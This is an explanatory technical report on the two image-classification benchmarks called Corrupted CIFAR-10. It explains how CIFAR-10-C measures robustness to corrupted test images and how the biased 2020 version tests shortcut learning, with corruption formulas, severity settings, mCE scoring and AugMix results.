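# Corrupted CIFAR-10: what image corruptions measure about robustness, shortcut learning and reliance on backgrounds

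## Two benchmarks with one name

Corrupted CIFAR-10 is the name of two different machine-learning benchmarks. Both start from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and degrade the photographs with effects such as noise, blur, fog or heavy compression. The first, from 2019, degrades only the test photographs, and its score reflects how much accuracy a trained image classifier loses. The second, from 2020, also degrades the training photographs, using kinds of damage that indicate what each picture shows. Its score reflects whether the classifier learned to recognise the damage rather than the object. Both benchmarks apply the effect to the entire photograph, so it is wrong to describe Corrupted CIFAR-10 as adding noise and textures to the backgrounds of images.

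### CIFAR-10 and test accuracy

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made CIFAR-10 by labelling part of a much larger collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, each class has 5,000 photographs for training and 1,000 for testing, and the classes don't overlap. Pickup trucks, which could count as either automobiles or trucks, are in neither class. Each photograph is only 32 by 32 pixels, so a frog appears as a green or brown patch with legs a few pixels in size. A computer stores each photograph as 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel.

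According to UCI, a public repository of datasets, CIFAR-10 was created in 2009 to evaluate generative models, which produce images instead of classifying them. Researchers later began using it to test image recognition. The larger collection it was drawn from was since retracted, which UCI attributes to the sensitive content that images from the web can contain, but CIFAR-10 remains in everyday use.

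An image classifier is a program that takes in those 3,072 numbers and outputs one of the ten class names. It is nearly always a neural network, which calculates its answer using a large set of adjustable numbers. The network learns the classes from the 50,000 training photographs, without hand-written rules. Researchers run it on these photographs repeatedly, adjusting the numbers slightly each time to bring its answers closer to the correct labels. They then run it on the 10,000 test photographs, which they kept out of training, and the share it gets right is the test accuracy. Random guessing would score about 10%, because the ten classes are equally common. An early network that Krizhevsky lists as a baseline reached 82%, or 89% when its training also included altered copies of the photographs. Later networks scored much higher.

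CIFAR-10's test photographs are a random sample from the same pool as its training photographs. High test accuracy therefore shows that a network can classify more pictures of the same kind, but not how it does so, because any regularity that runs through the whole pool will help on the test, whether or not it has anything to do with the objects being classified. Researchers therefore also test under a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets later. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey, treats such shifts as a hazard of deployment, where inputs can change into ones the system is not equipped to handle. The two Corrupted CIFAR-10 benchmarks deliberately create shifts that the experimenter can control.

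### One frog, two shifts

Take a photograph of a frog and a blur filter, which smears each pixel into its neighbours.

Suppose a researcher trains a network on the original CIFAR-10 images and then blurs the test images. The blur gives no clue to the label, because it is applied to every class. It only removes detail, such as the outline of a frog's leg or the speckle of its skin. If the network classifies a frog correctly in the clean image but not in the blurred one, its answer depended on some detail that the blur removed. The drop in accuracy across all the test images measures how robust the network is to blur.

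Now suppose the researcher blurs nearly all of the *training* frogs and almost nothing else, while most of the trucks get noise and most of the birds get fog. A network could sort almost the whole training set correctly by identifying the effect, without learning anything about frogs, and ordinary training doesn't penalize this. In this case the test score shows which cue the network learned, because the test frogs come without the blur. A network that learned about frogs should recognize a clean one easily, since the picture is if anything clearer, but one that learned about blur will get it wrong, even though no person would find the picture hard. The second network will also label a frog in fog as a bird, because fog went with birds in training.

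Corrupted training images create the kind of shortcut studied in the 2020 benchmark only when the corruption correlates with the class. If the researcher had blurred half the photographs in every class, blur would not have predicted the class, and the network would just have trained on poorer pictures.

Success in one of these experiments is weak evidence of success in the other. A network trained on clean photographs may classify blurred frogs well, yet still learn to rely on blur if it is given a training set in which blur nearly always means "frog". *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) calls the first situation an "unseen data shift", in which a property of the images takes values at test time that never occurred in training. It calls the second a "spurious correlation", in which a property and the label are correlated in training but not at test time. The paper also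 describes an intermediate case, "low-data drift", in which the training set contains only a few images with the property.

### Which papers mean which

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced the version with clean training images. Their main benchmark was ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of a much larger photograph collection, and they released CIFAR-10-C alongside it. They ask researchers not to train on the corrupted images, so that the benchmark tests how a network handles corruptions it has not seen. The official download, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), therefore contains corrupted copies of only the test photographs, at five "severities". This convention has lasted, and *ODF-Net* (November 2026) still emphasizes that it used no corrupted training images.

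The version with a shortcut in the training set comes from Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*. They borrowed the 2019 corruptions and paired each class with one of them. *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) describes the result plainly: each class has a privileged type of noise, so that, for instance, most of the truck images carry Gaussian blur. In the copy that *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) uses, birds are often foggy and ships often pixelated. (The blurred frogs above are only an illustration.)

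Nam and colleagues called their dataset Corrupted CIFAR-10, and most work on shortcuts uses the name the same way. But the name also fits CIFAR-10-C. The machine-learning library TensorFlow lists CIFAR-10-C in its catalogue as "Cifar10Corrupted", with a test set but no training set. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses "Corrupted CIFAR-10" as the heading for an experiment on CIFAR-10-C. The experiment departs from the 2019 rules by using corrupted images for 10% of its training set and 90% of its test set, which makes it closer to low-data drift than to either benchmark.

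Citations add to the confusion. *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* and *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) both describe the dataset with class-linked corruptions and cite Hendrycks and Dietterich for it. The corruptions come from their paper, but it contains no biased training set and warns against training on corrupted images. The name is also used for custom variants. For example, *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) uses it for a training set in which four corruptions are each applied to a pair of classes and the last two classes stay clean, so the corruption only narrows the answer to two classes.

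In the rest of this report, "CIFAR-10-C" means the 2019 test set and "biased Corrupted CIFAR-10" means the 2020 dataset. Readers who see only "Corrupted CIFAR-10" in a paper can usually tell which is meant by checking whether the training images are corrupted and, if they are, whether the corruption depends on the class.

### The whole picture, frog included

Neither benchmark separates an object from its background. In YAMLE, a software library that includes an adapted copy of the 2019 corruption code, each corruption is a short function that takes a photograph, its size and a severity. None of these inputs marks where the object is, so the function can't alter only the background. The corruptions process every pixel but don't always change every one. Impulse noise, which turns scattered values fully dark or fully bright, alters only about 1% to 7% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image, and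 these can fall anywhere on the object or the background.

Altering only the background of an image requires extra information. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) defines the foreground with a mask, a grid the size of the image that has ones on the object and zeros on the background. CIFAR-10 doesn't include such masks. Moayeri (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds*, used object outlines to compare noise on objects with noise on backgrounds, and *Better May Not Be Fairer* (2022) had to label the background colours of CIFAR-10 images by hand.

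In biased Corrupted CIFAR-10, the corruption changes the object as well as the background, so cropping out the background doesn't remove it. If a photo of a frog in a pond is blurred, for example, a network could detect the blur from the frog's soft edges alone. Nor can the clean frog be recovered, because many corruptions, including blurring, pixelation and JPEG compression, permanently destroy part of the original image, as *Latent Adversarial Debiasing* (2020) points out. A network's failure on this benchmark is therefore evidence that it used the corruption, but not that it used the background.

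The background interpretation better fits BiasedMNIST, a set of handwritten digits that *Bias In, Bias Out?* uses alongside the corrupted photographs. In BiasedMNIST, the colour that predicts the digit is in the background. In Colored MNIST, the digit dataset that Nam and colleagues use, the colour is on the digit itself. In biased Corrupted CIFAR-10, the corruption that predicts the class affects both the object and the background.

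Nam and colleagues open their paper with a background example, in which boats are the only objects that appear on water, to illustrate shortcuts in general. They use the term "texture bias" for their corrupted photographs, and later papers have kept it, though it fits only some of the corruptions. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021) refers to ten types of texture bias and gives frost and brightness as examples. *Hybrid Sample Synthesis-based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting* (2023) includes "original", meaning no corruption, among its texture biases.

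Texture, in the ordinary sense, is the fine pattern of a surface, such as the mottling of a frog's skin. Background is everything in the frame except the frog, whatever its pattern. Image quality is how sharp, bright or noisy the whole picture is. Most of the corruptions change image quality, and they may also change texture. Blur removes the mottling and frost lays a new pattern over it, while a mild change of brightness leaves it mostly intact. Researchers who want to study texture or background specifically use other images. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) uses a separate dataset for each, one of birds on matching backgrounds and another of pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture.

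### Words for shortcuts

A spurious feature, or shortcut, predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection with the class. Blur on the training frogs is an example. Which feature counts as spurious depends on the task. Every image in biased Corrupted CIFAR-10 has an object and a corruption, and if the task were to name the corruption instead of the object, the object would be the shortcut.

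An image is *bias-aligned* if it carries the corruption paired with its class, and *bias-conflicting* if it carries a corruption paired with another class. If blur is paired with frogs and fog with birds, a blurred frog is bias-aligned, while a frog in fog and a blurred bird are both bias-conflicting. Equivalently, Nam and colleagues describe bias-aligned images as those that a rule using only the spurious feature gets right, and bias-conflicting images as those it gets wrong. "Bias" here means a lopsided association in the data, not necessarily prejudice, although the same researchers also use these terms for datasets of faces, where the spurious feature may be gender.

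The *alignment ratio* is the share of training images that are bias-aligned. Nam and colleagues set it between 95% and 99.5%. At 99%, about 4,950 of the 5,000 training frogs would be blurred and some 50 would carry one of the other nine corruptions, while about 50 blurred photographs would show something other than a frog. Only those hundred or so of the 50,000 training images distinguish "frog" from "blurred". At 100% there would be none, and the labels would fit "frog" and "blurred" equally well. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* therefore requires at least one exception, since the correct label is otherwise undefined, but *Latent Adversarial Debiasing* used a ratio of 100%.

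## 2019: a test set of corrupted images

When Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich designed their benchmark, "robustness" in image recognition had come to mean mostly resistance to adversarial examples, images that someone alters very slightly in order to make a particular classifier fail. They wanted to measure something more ordinary. Cameras shake, lenses ice over and files get compressed, and none of this damage is chosen to suit the classifier. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* they define corruption robustness as average accuracy over a set of corruptions:

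$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[P_{(x,y) \sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image and $y$ its label, both drawn from the usual test distribution $D$; $f$ is the classifier, and $c$ is a corruption drawn from the set $C$. Adversarial robustness depends on the worst small change to each image, whereas this quantity is an average over corruptions chosen without regard to the classifier. Strictly, the average should weight each corruption by how often it occurs in the world, but the paper doesn't give those frequencies, and its score weights every corruption equally.

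### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

The main benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies fifteen corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They fall into four families:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression

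Hendrycks and Dietterich give a physical cause for most of the corruptions. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and brightness varies with daylight, which is presumably why it counts as weather. The families are loosely defined, though. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) puts contrast under weather, which changes the averages for two families but not the average over all fifteen corruptions.

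Each corruption comes at five severities, so there are 75 combinations. Many corruptions are also randomized, so each foggy image has a different fog pattern. Researchers can tune their methods on four further corruptions, one from each family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation.

CIFAR-10-C applies the same operations, with different settings, to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. The download, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*, has one array file per corruption and a separate file for the labels. Each corruption file contains the photographs at five severity levels, with severity 1 in the first 10,000 images and severity 5 in the last 10,000. The fifteen main corruptions produce 750,000 test images, and the four extra ones bring the total to 950,000. TensorFlow splits these into 95 test sets of 10,000, one for each combination of corruption and severity.

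Because the corrupted images are saved, everyone can test on the same random draws. For this reason, the code's readme, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, strongly recommends the saved ImageNet-C files over corruptions computed afresh. However, ImageNet-C's images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a photograph with Gaussian noise also has a little JPEG damage. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) found the released files significantly harder for classifiers than the same corruptions applied in memory. CIFAR-10-C doesn't have this problem, because its array files keep the pixel values without further compression.

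### Noise, blur and brightness, one pixel at a time

The settings below come from YAMLE, whose adapted copy of the original code has separate constants for images 32 pixels wide or less. Before applying the noise, blur and brightness operations, the code divides the stored pixel values by 255, which changes their range from 0–255 to 0–1. For example, a mid-green pixel on a frog's back with red, green and blue values of 102, 153 and 51 would then have values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2.

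**Gaussian noise** adds a random number to each of the three values separately. In the notation of *ConwayNet* (2026), which writes out the three noise corruptions,

$$\tilde{x}_i = \mathrm{clip}(x_i + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, c^2)$$

where $x_i$ is one colour value of one pixel, $c$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and "clip" sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. At severity 5 on CIFAR-10, $c$ is 0.10. Suppose the three random draws are +0.05, −0.12 and +0.03. The pixel becomes 0.45, 0.48 and 0.23, or about 115, 122 and 59 on the original scale, and the green has turned to a dull olive. At severity 1, where $c$ is 0.04, the same draws would shrink to +0.02, −0.048 and +0.012, and the pixel would still be plainly green. Its neighbours get different draws, so what was a smooth patch of skin becomes speckled.

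**Impulse noise** leaves most values alone and destroys the rest. *ConwayNet* describes it with a single number $c$, the chance that a value is replaced, and a replacement is as likely to be 0 as 1:

$$P(\tilde{x}_i = 0) = P(\tilde{x}_i = 1) = \tfrac{c}{2}, \qquad P(\tilde{x}_i = x_i) = 1 - c$$

At severity 5, $c$ is 0.07, which replaces about 215 of the 3,072 values in a photograph. Because the draw is separate for each colour, the specks are usually coloured instead of black or white. If only the green value of the frog pixel drops to 0, the pixel turns dark purple. Separate draws also spread the changes over more than 7% of the pixels, since the chance that at least one of a pixel's three values changes is $1 - 0.93^3$, or about 20%.

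**Defocus blur** replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours:

$$\tilde{x}(p) = \sum_q k(q)\, x(p+q)$$

Here $p$ is the pixel's position, $q$ runs over nearby offsets, and the weights $k(q)$ add up to 1. The weights form a small disk, imitating how an out-of-focus lens spreads a point of light. At severity 5 on CIFAR-10, the disk has a radius of 1.5 pixels and covers a 3 by 3 square, so each pixel becomes the plain average of nine. Suppose the frog's eye is a single dark pixel with a green value of 0.1, surrounded by eight pixels at 0.6. The blur raises the eye's green value to $(0.1 + 8 \times 0.6)/9$, or about 0.54, which makes the eye barely visible. At severity 1, the radius is only 0.3, so the disk contains only the centre pixel, and the blur comes from a step that softens the disk's edge. The centre then keeps about 84% of the weight, and the eye, at about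 0.18, is still easy to see.

**Brightness** involves no chance. The code converts each pixel from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and value, where "value" is the largest of the three colour numbers. It adds a constant to the value, clips the result at 1 and converts back:

$$V' = \min(V + c,\, 1)$$

With hue and saturation fixed, this multiplies all three colours by $V'/V$. The frog pixel has $V = 0.6$, and at severity 5 the constant is 0.30, so $V'$ is 0.9 and each colour value grows by half. The pixel goes from 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3, a lighter shade of the same green. Unlike the noise, this shift is the same for any two pixels of the same colour, so the frog's markings mostly survive. But any pixel whose value was already 0.7 or more ends up at exactly 1, so a pale sky loses its gradations of brightness.

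The constants for these four operations and two others, in order of severity from 1 to 5, are:

| Corruption | What the constant sets | CIFAR-10 size | ImageNet size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation | 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 |
| Impulse noise | share of values replaced | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 | 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.17, 0.27 |
| Defocus blur | disk radius in pixels | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
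| Brightness | amount added | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |
| Pixelation | share of width kept | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 |
| JPEG compression | quality setting | 80, 65, 58, 50, 40 | 25, 18, 15, 10, 7 |

### What changes at 32 by 32 pixels

Every CIFAR-10 setting in the table is milder than its ImageNet counterpart, but the task isn't necessarily easier, because a CIFAR-10 photograph contains very little detail even before it is corrupted.

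Pixelation, the clearest case, shrinks the image and then enlarges it again. At severity 5, the highest level, ImageNet-C shrinks a photograph 224 pixels wide to 56 by 56. That leaves 3,136 blocks of colour, about three times as many as the 1,024 pixels in a clean CIFAR-10 image. CIFAR-10-C at the same severity goes from 32 by 32 down to 20 by 20, or 400 blocks. Since 20 doesn't divide evenly into 32, twelve of the twenty columns end up two pixels wide and the other eight one pixel wide, which produces an irregular grid that is barely visible in larger images.

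The strongest defocus blur is similar for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 relative to image size. The blur disk is about 21 pixels across for ImageNet and three for CIFAR-10, which is about 9% of the image width in both cases. But the code can't vary the blur as finely for CIFAR-10. ImageNet's disks with radii of three, four and six pixels keep their shape, while at CIFAR-10's three lowest severities the disk shrinks to a single pixel.

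The opposite is true of noise, because a large photograph has many pixels for each part of the object, and a network can average the noise out. If an ImageNet image with severity 5 noise were shrunk to 32 by 32, each new pixel would be the mean of 49 old ones, and the noise's standard deviation would fall by a factor of seven, from 0.38 to roughly 0.05 (ignoring clipping). That is between severities 1 and 2 in CIFAR-10-C. A noise setting of 0.10 may therefore hide more of a frog that is only 20 pixels long than a setting of 0.38 hides of a frog in a large photograph.

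Severity is best read as a rank within one corruption, and a higher level doesn't always strengthen every part of that corruption. In YAMLE's settings for small images, frosted glass blur uses less smoothing at severity 4 than at severity 3 but shuffles neighbouring pixels twice instead of once. Elastic transformation combines a skew of the whole image, which weakens as severity rises, with local stretching, which is absent at severity 1 and then grows. Equal severity doesn't imply equal difficulty across corruptions. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) built their own severity scales for ten corruptions and calibrated them with two standard measures of image similarity. At severity 5, the accuracy of one of their ImageNet classifiers still ranged from 5% under Gaussian noise to 47% when patches of the image were masked.

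### From 75 error rates to one score

Testing a classifier on ImageNet-C gives an error rate $E_{s,c}$ for each severity $s$ and corruption $c$, meaning the share of images for which its first guess is wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich didn't want to average these directly, because some corruptions are harder than others and fog usually hides an object more than extra brightness does. They divide by the errors of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012:

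$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the mean of the fifteen $CE_c$ values, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. A worse network can score above 100, so mCE is not the share of images misclassified.

Dividing by AlexNet's error also gives more weight to corruptions on which AlexNet makes fewer errors. AlexNet's average error is 56.5% under the brightness corruption and 92.3% under impulse noise, according to the appendix of *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Reducing a classifier's error by one percentage point on brightened images therefore improves its mCE about 1.6 times as much as the same reduction on images with impulse noise.

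A low mCE can come from two sources. The classifier may resist corruption, or it may simply be good at recognising objects, with or without corruption. The second score, relative mCE, subtracts the error on clean images before dividing:

$$\text{Relative } CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

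(The paper prints the formula without the inner brackets, which could mean that the clean error comes off only once. Its published figures fit only if one subtracts it at every severity, as here.)

Papers on CIFAR-10-C usually skip the normalisation. *AugMix* (2019), which introduces a training method based on mixing altered copies of an image, averages the plain errors over the fifteen corruptions for CIFAR-10-C and divides by AlexNet's errors only for ImageNet-C. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists plain accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that the mCE can use any baseline, even one that is always wrong, in which case it equals the mean error.

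Papers can still differ in what they average. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses only severity 5, following earlier work on networks that adjust themselves during testing. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) makes one mixed test set per severity, with one of the fifteen corruptions applied to each image. An accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 is not comparable with one averaged over all five severities.

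The absolute and relative scores can disagree. Suppose network A misclassifies 5% of clean test images and 25% of corrupted ones, while network B misclassifies 12% and 28%.

| | Clean error | Mean corrupted error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 5% | 25% | 20 points |
| Network B | 12% | 28% | 16 points |

A has the lower mean error, but B's error increases less. The two measures still disagree after normalising. Against a baseline with 20% clean error and 50% corrupted error, the absolute scores are 50 for A and 56 for B, while the relative scores are 67 for A and 53 for B. Someone who has to classify corrupted photographs should choose A, because it makes fewer mistakes on them. The relative score is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a change to a network made it less sensitive to corruption or only better at the task in general. Its weakness as a target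 is that a network that guesses at random on every image has no increase in error under corruption.

### The first results

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a series of existing networks on ImageNet-C, all trained on clean images. A selection of their results, in order of mCE:

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
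| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015 and a standard point of comparison, has an mCE of 76.7 against AlexNet's 100, so it makes substantially fewer errors on corrupted images. But its relative mCE is 105.0, which means that corruption raises its error rate slightly more than it raises AlexNet's.

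Multiplying ResNet-50's corruption error for each of the fifteen corruptions by AlexNet's error rate on that corruption gives ResNet-50's plain error rate, to within rounding. The mean error rate on corrupted images is about 79% for AlexNet and about 61% for ResNet-50, a gap of 18 points. The gap on clean images is almost 20 points, so the whole of ResNet-50's advantage on corrupted images was already there on clean ones. The paper concludes that from AlexNet to ResNet "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed".

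This doesn't necessarily mean there was no progress, because subtraction isn't the only way to take clean accuracy into account. AlexNet classifies 56.5% of clean images correctly and about 21% of corrupted ones, so it keeps a little over a third of its accuracy. ResNet-50 drops from about 76% to 39%, so it keeps about half. It loses more percentage points than AlexNet, partly because its clean accuracy is higher. ResNet-50 is therefore more robust by the share of accuracy kept, but not by the points lost, which are what the relative mCE counts.

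ResNet-50's relative error also varies widely around the 105.0 average. It is 62 for brightness, 132 for JPEG compression and 146 for elastic transformation. The JPEG ratio is high because ResNet-50 loses about 23 points while AlexNet loses only 17, but both networks lose far fewer points to JPEG compression than to noise.

The stagnation did not extend to every network of the time, and clean accuracy can't fully explain the exceptions. DenseNet and ResNeXt, later designs that combine more internal features at each stage, both beat AlexNet on the relative score as well. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but still has a lower mCE. Going from ResNeXt-50 to the larger ResNeXt-101 cut clean error by about two points and mCE by six.

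A failed experiment in the same paper supports testing many corruptions together. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried denoising images before classifying them, and ResNet-50's mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They attribute this to the denoising program also smoothing away fine detail in images that had no noise, which cancelled the gains on noisy images. On a benchmark made only of noisy images, denoising could have looked like an improvement.

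### The rule against training on the corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich let researchers train on the ImageNet training set and any other data, but discourage training on the benchmark's own corruptions. They ask anyone who does so to state it clearly. They allow cropping, mirroring and distortions outside the benchmark, such as uniform noise.

Their reason is that training on the test corruptions would lead researchers to overestimate a model's robustness. People can deal with a new Instagram filter the first time they see it, but a network trained on one kind of corruption may not cope with another. The paper cites earlier experiments in which networks trained on one type of blur did not cope with other types. A network trained on all fifteen corruptions might score very well and still fail on a sixteenth, which the score would not measure.

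The rule clearly forbids copying the test corruptions but is less clear about similar ones. It allows uniform noise but not Gaussian noise, though both add an independent random number to every value. The validation corruptions also closely resemble the test corruptions. Speckle noise, for instance, is Gaussian noise multiplied by the pixel's brightness, so tuning a method on it is likely to help more with the noise corruptions than with fog.

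Later researchers have mostly dealt with this by disclosing it. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network trained with Gaussian noise and notes that CIFAR-10-C contains the same noise. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) trains on Gaussian noise at the exact strengths used in ImageNet-C, and reports results both with and without the benchmark's noise family. The results without it are the relevant ones for unseen corruptions.

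The rule underpins the paper's broadest claim, that better performance on ImageNet-C "should indicate general robustness gains" because the corruptions are diverse and numerous. In 2019 this claim rested on the benchmark's design, and later work had to test it. An early readme for the code of *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* recommends CIFAR-10-C for "even quicker experimentation", but warns that improvements on it may be much less indicative of improvements on ImageNet-C. The later readme that Ecosyste.ms copied keeps the recommendation but omits the warning.

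## 2019 to 2026: what raises the corruption score, and whether the gains carry over

In 2019 a typical network trained on clean photographs misclassified more than a quarter of the images in CIFAR-10-C. By the end of 2025 the lowest error rate had fallen to about 6.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich had expected gains like this to indicate general robustness. Whether they do depends on how researchers obtained them. They mostly used data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the photographs. An altered copy can resemble a test corruption even when the rules exclude the corruption itself from training.

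### AugMix and the first large gains

AugMix, published in December 2019, varies the distortions in training so much that a network has little to memorise. Long sequences of operations would also add variety, but they soon make a photograph unrecognisable. AugMix therefore uses short sequences and averages their results. For each training photograph, the program:

1. builds three chains, each of one to three operations drawn at random from a list that includes rotating, shifting and posterizing (reducing the number of colour levels);
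2. applies each chain to the original, which produces three altered copies;
3. draws three random weights that add up to 1 and averages the copies with them, pixel by pixel;
4. draws another random number $m$ between 0 and 1 and blends the average with the original.

In symbols,

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x_{\text{orig}} + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x_{\text{orig}})$$

If $m$ is 0.4 and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the new photograph is 40% the original frog, 30% the first altered copy, 18% the second and 12% the third. It still shows a frog, with faint displaced or discoloured copies laid over it.

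The second ingredient is a consistency loss. The program makes two such blends of each photograph and runs them and the original through the network, which gives three sets of class probabilities. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{orig}}, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};\, p_{\text{augmix1}};\, p_{\text{augmix2}})$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on the original photograph. The second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three sets of probabilities lie from their average $M$:

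$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{orig}}\|M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{augmix1}}\|M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{augmix2}}\|M]\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between two probability distributions. If the model gives all three versions a 90% probability of "frog", the divergence is zero. If it gives them 90%, 50% and 10%, and assigns the remaining probability to "bird", the divergence is about 0.25. This term doesn't use the label, so it penalises inconsistent answers whether or not they are right.

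*AugMix* compares the method with earlier ones on four networks. The averages are:

| Training | Clean error (%) | CIFAR-10-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (flips and crops only) | 5.4 | 29.0 |
| Cutout (hides part of the photograph) | 4.9 | 30.2 |
| CutMix (pastes in part of another photograph) | 5.0 | 30.3 |
| Adversarial training | 17.3 | 27.2 |
| AutoAugment (a learned mix of operations) | 5.0 | 26.0 |
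| Mixup (blends two photographs and their labels) | 5.2 | 23.5 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 12.5 |

Cutout and CutMix improved accuracy on clean photographs but slightly reduced it on corrupted ones, so the two accuracies don't always rise together. AugMix cut the error on corrupted photographs by more than half and left the error on clean ones almost unchanged.

Most of AugMix's gain comes from variety in the augmentations. On a Wide ResNet, one of the four networks, standard training gave an error of 26.9% on CIFAR-10-C. Applying one random chain of augmentations to each photograph reduced this to 17.0%, and adding the consistency loss reduced it to 14.7%. Mixing chains gave 13.1% without the consistency loss and 11.2% with it, which is the full method. More mixing doesn't always help, since combining AugMix with Mixup raised the error to 13.3%.

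AugMix follows the rule against training on the test corruptions. It excludes the contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout operations, and uses no operation that adds noise or blur.

### Noise, fog and spatial frequency

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) asked why training on one corruption helps with some others and hurts with the rest. They answered using Fourier analysis, which breaks an image into wave patterns, like stripes of different widths and directions. Wide stripes have a low spatial frequency and describe gradual changes, such as a pond darkening towards one side. Narrow stripes have a high frequency and describe changes from one pixel to the next, such as the speckle on a frog's skin.

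Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues subtracted the clean image from the corrupted one and analysed the difference to find which frequencies each corruption changes. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, so it has far more high-frequency content than a photograph. Many of the blurs also change high frequencies, because they remove fine detail. Fog and contrast mostly change low frequencies.

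This suggests a trade-off. Noise makes fine detail unreliable, so a network trained on noisy photographs should learn to ignore it and rely on broad patterns, which are what fog and low contrast disturb. Yin and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with Gaussian noise of varying strength, up to a standard deviation of 0.1, and compared it with a standard network and one trained with AutoAugment. These are some of their accuracies, averaged over the five severities:

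| Test images | Standard (%) | Gaussian noise (%) | AutoAugment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 78.3 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 85.6 |
| Frosted glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 76.2 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 90.8 | 81.4 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 84.9 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 95.3 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 86.1 |

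(Their fifteen corruptions include speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost.)

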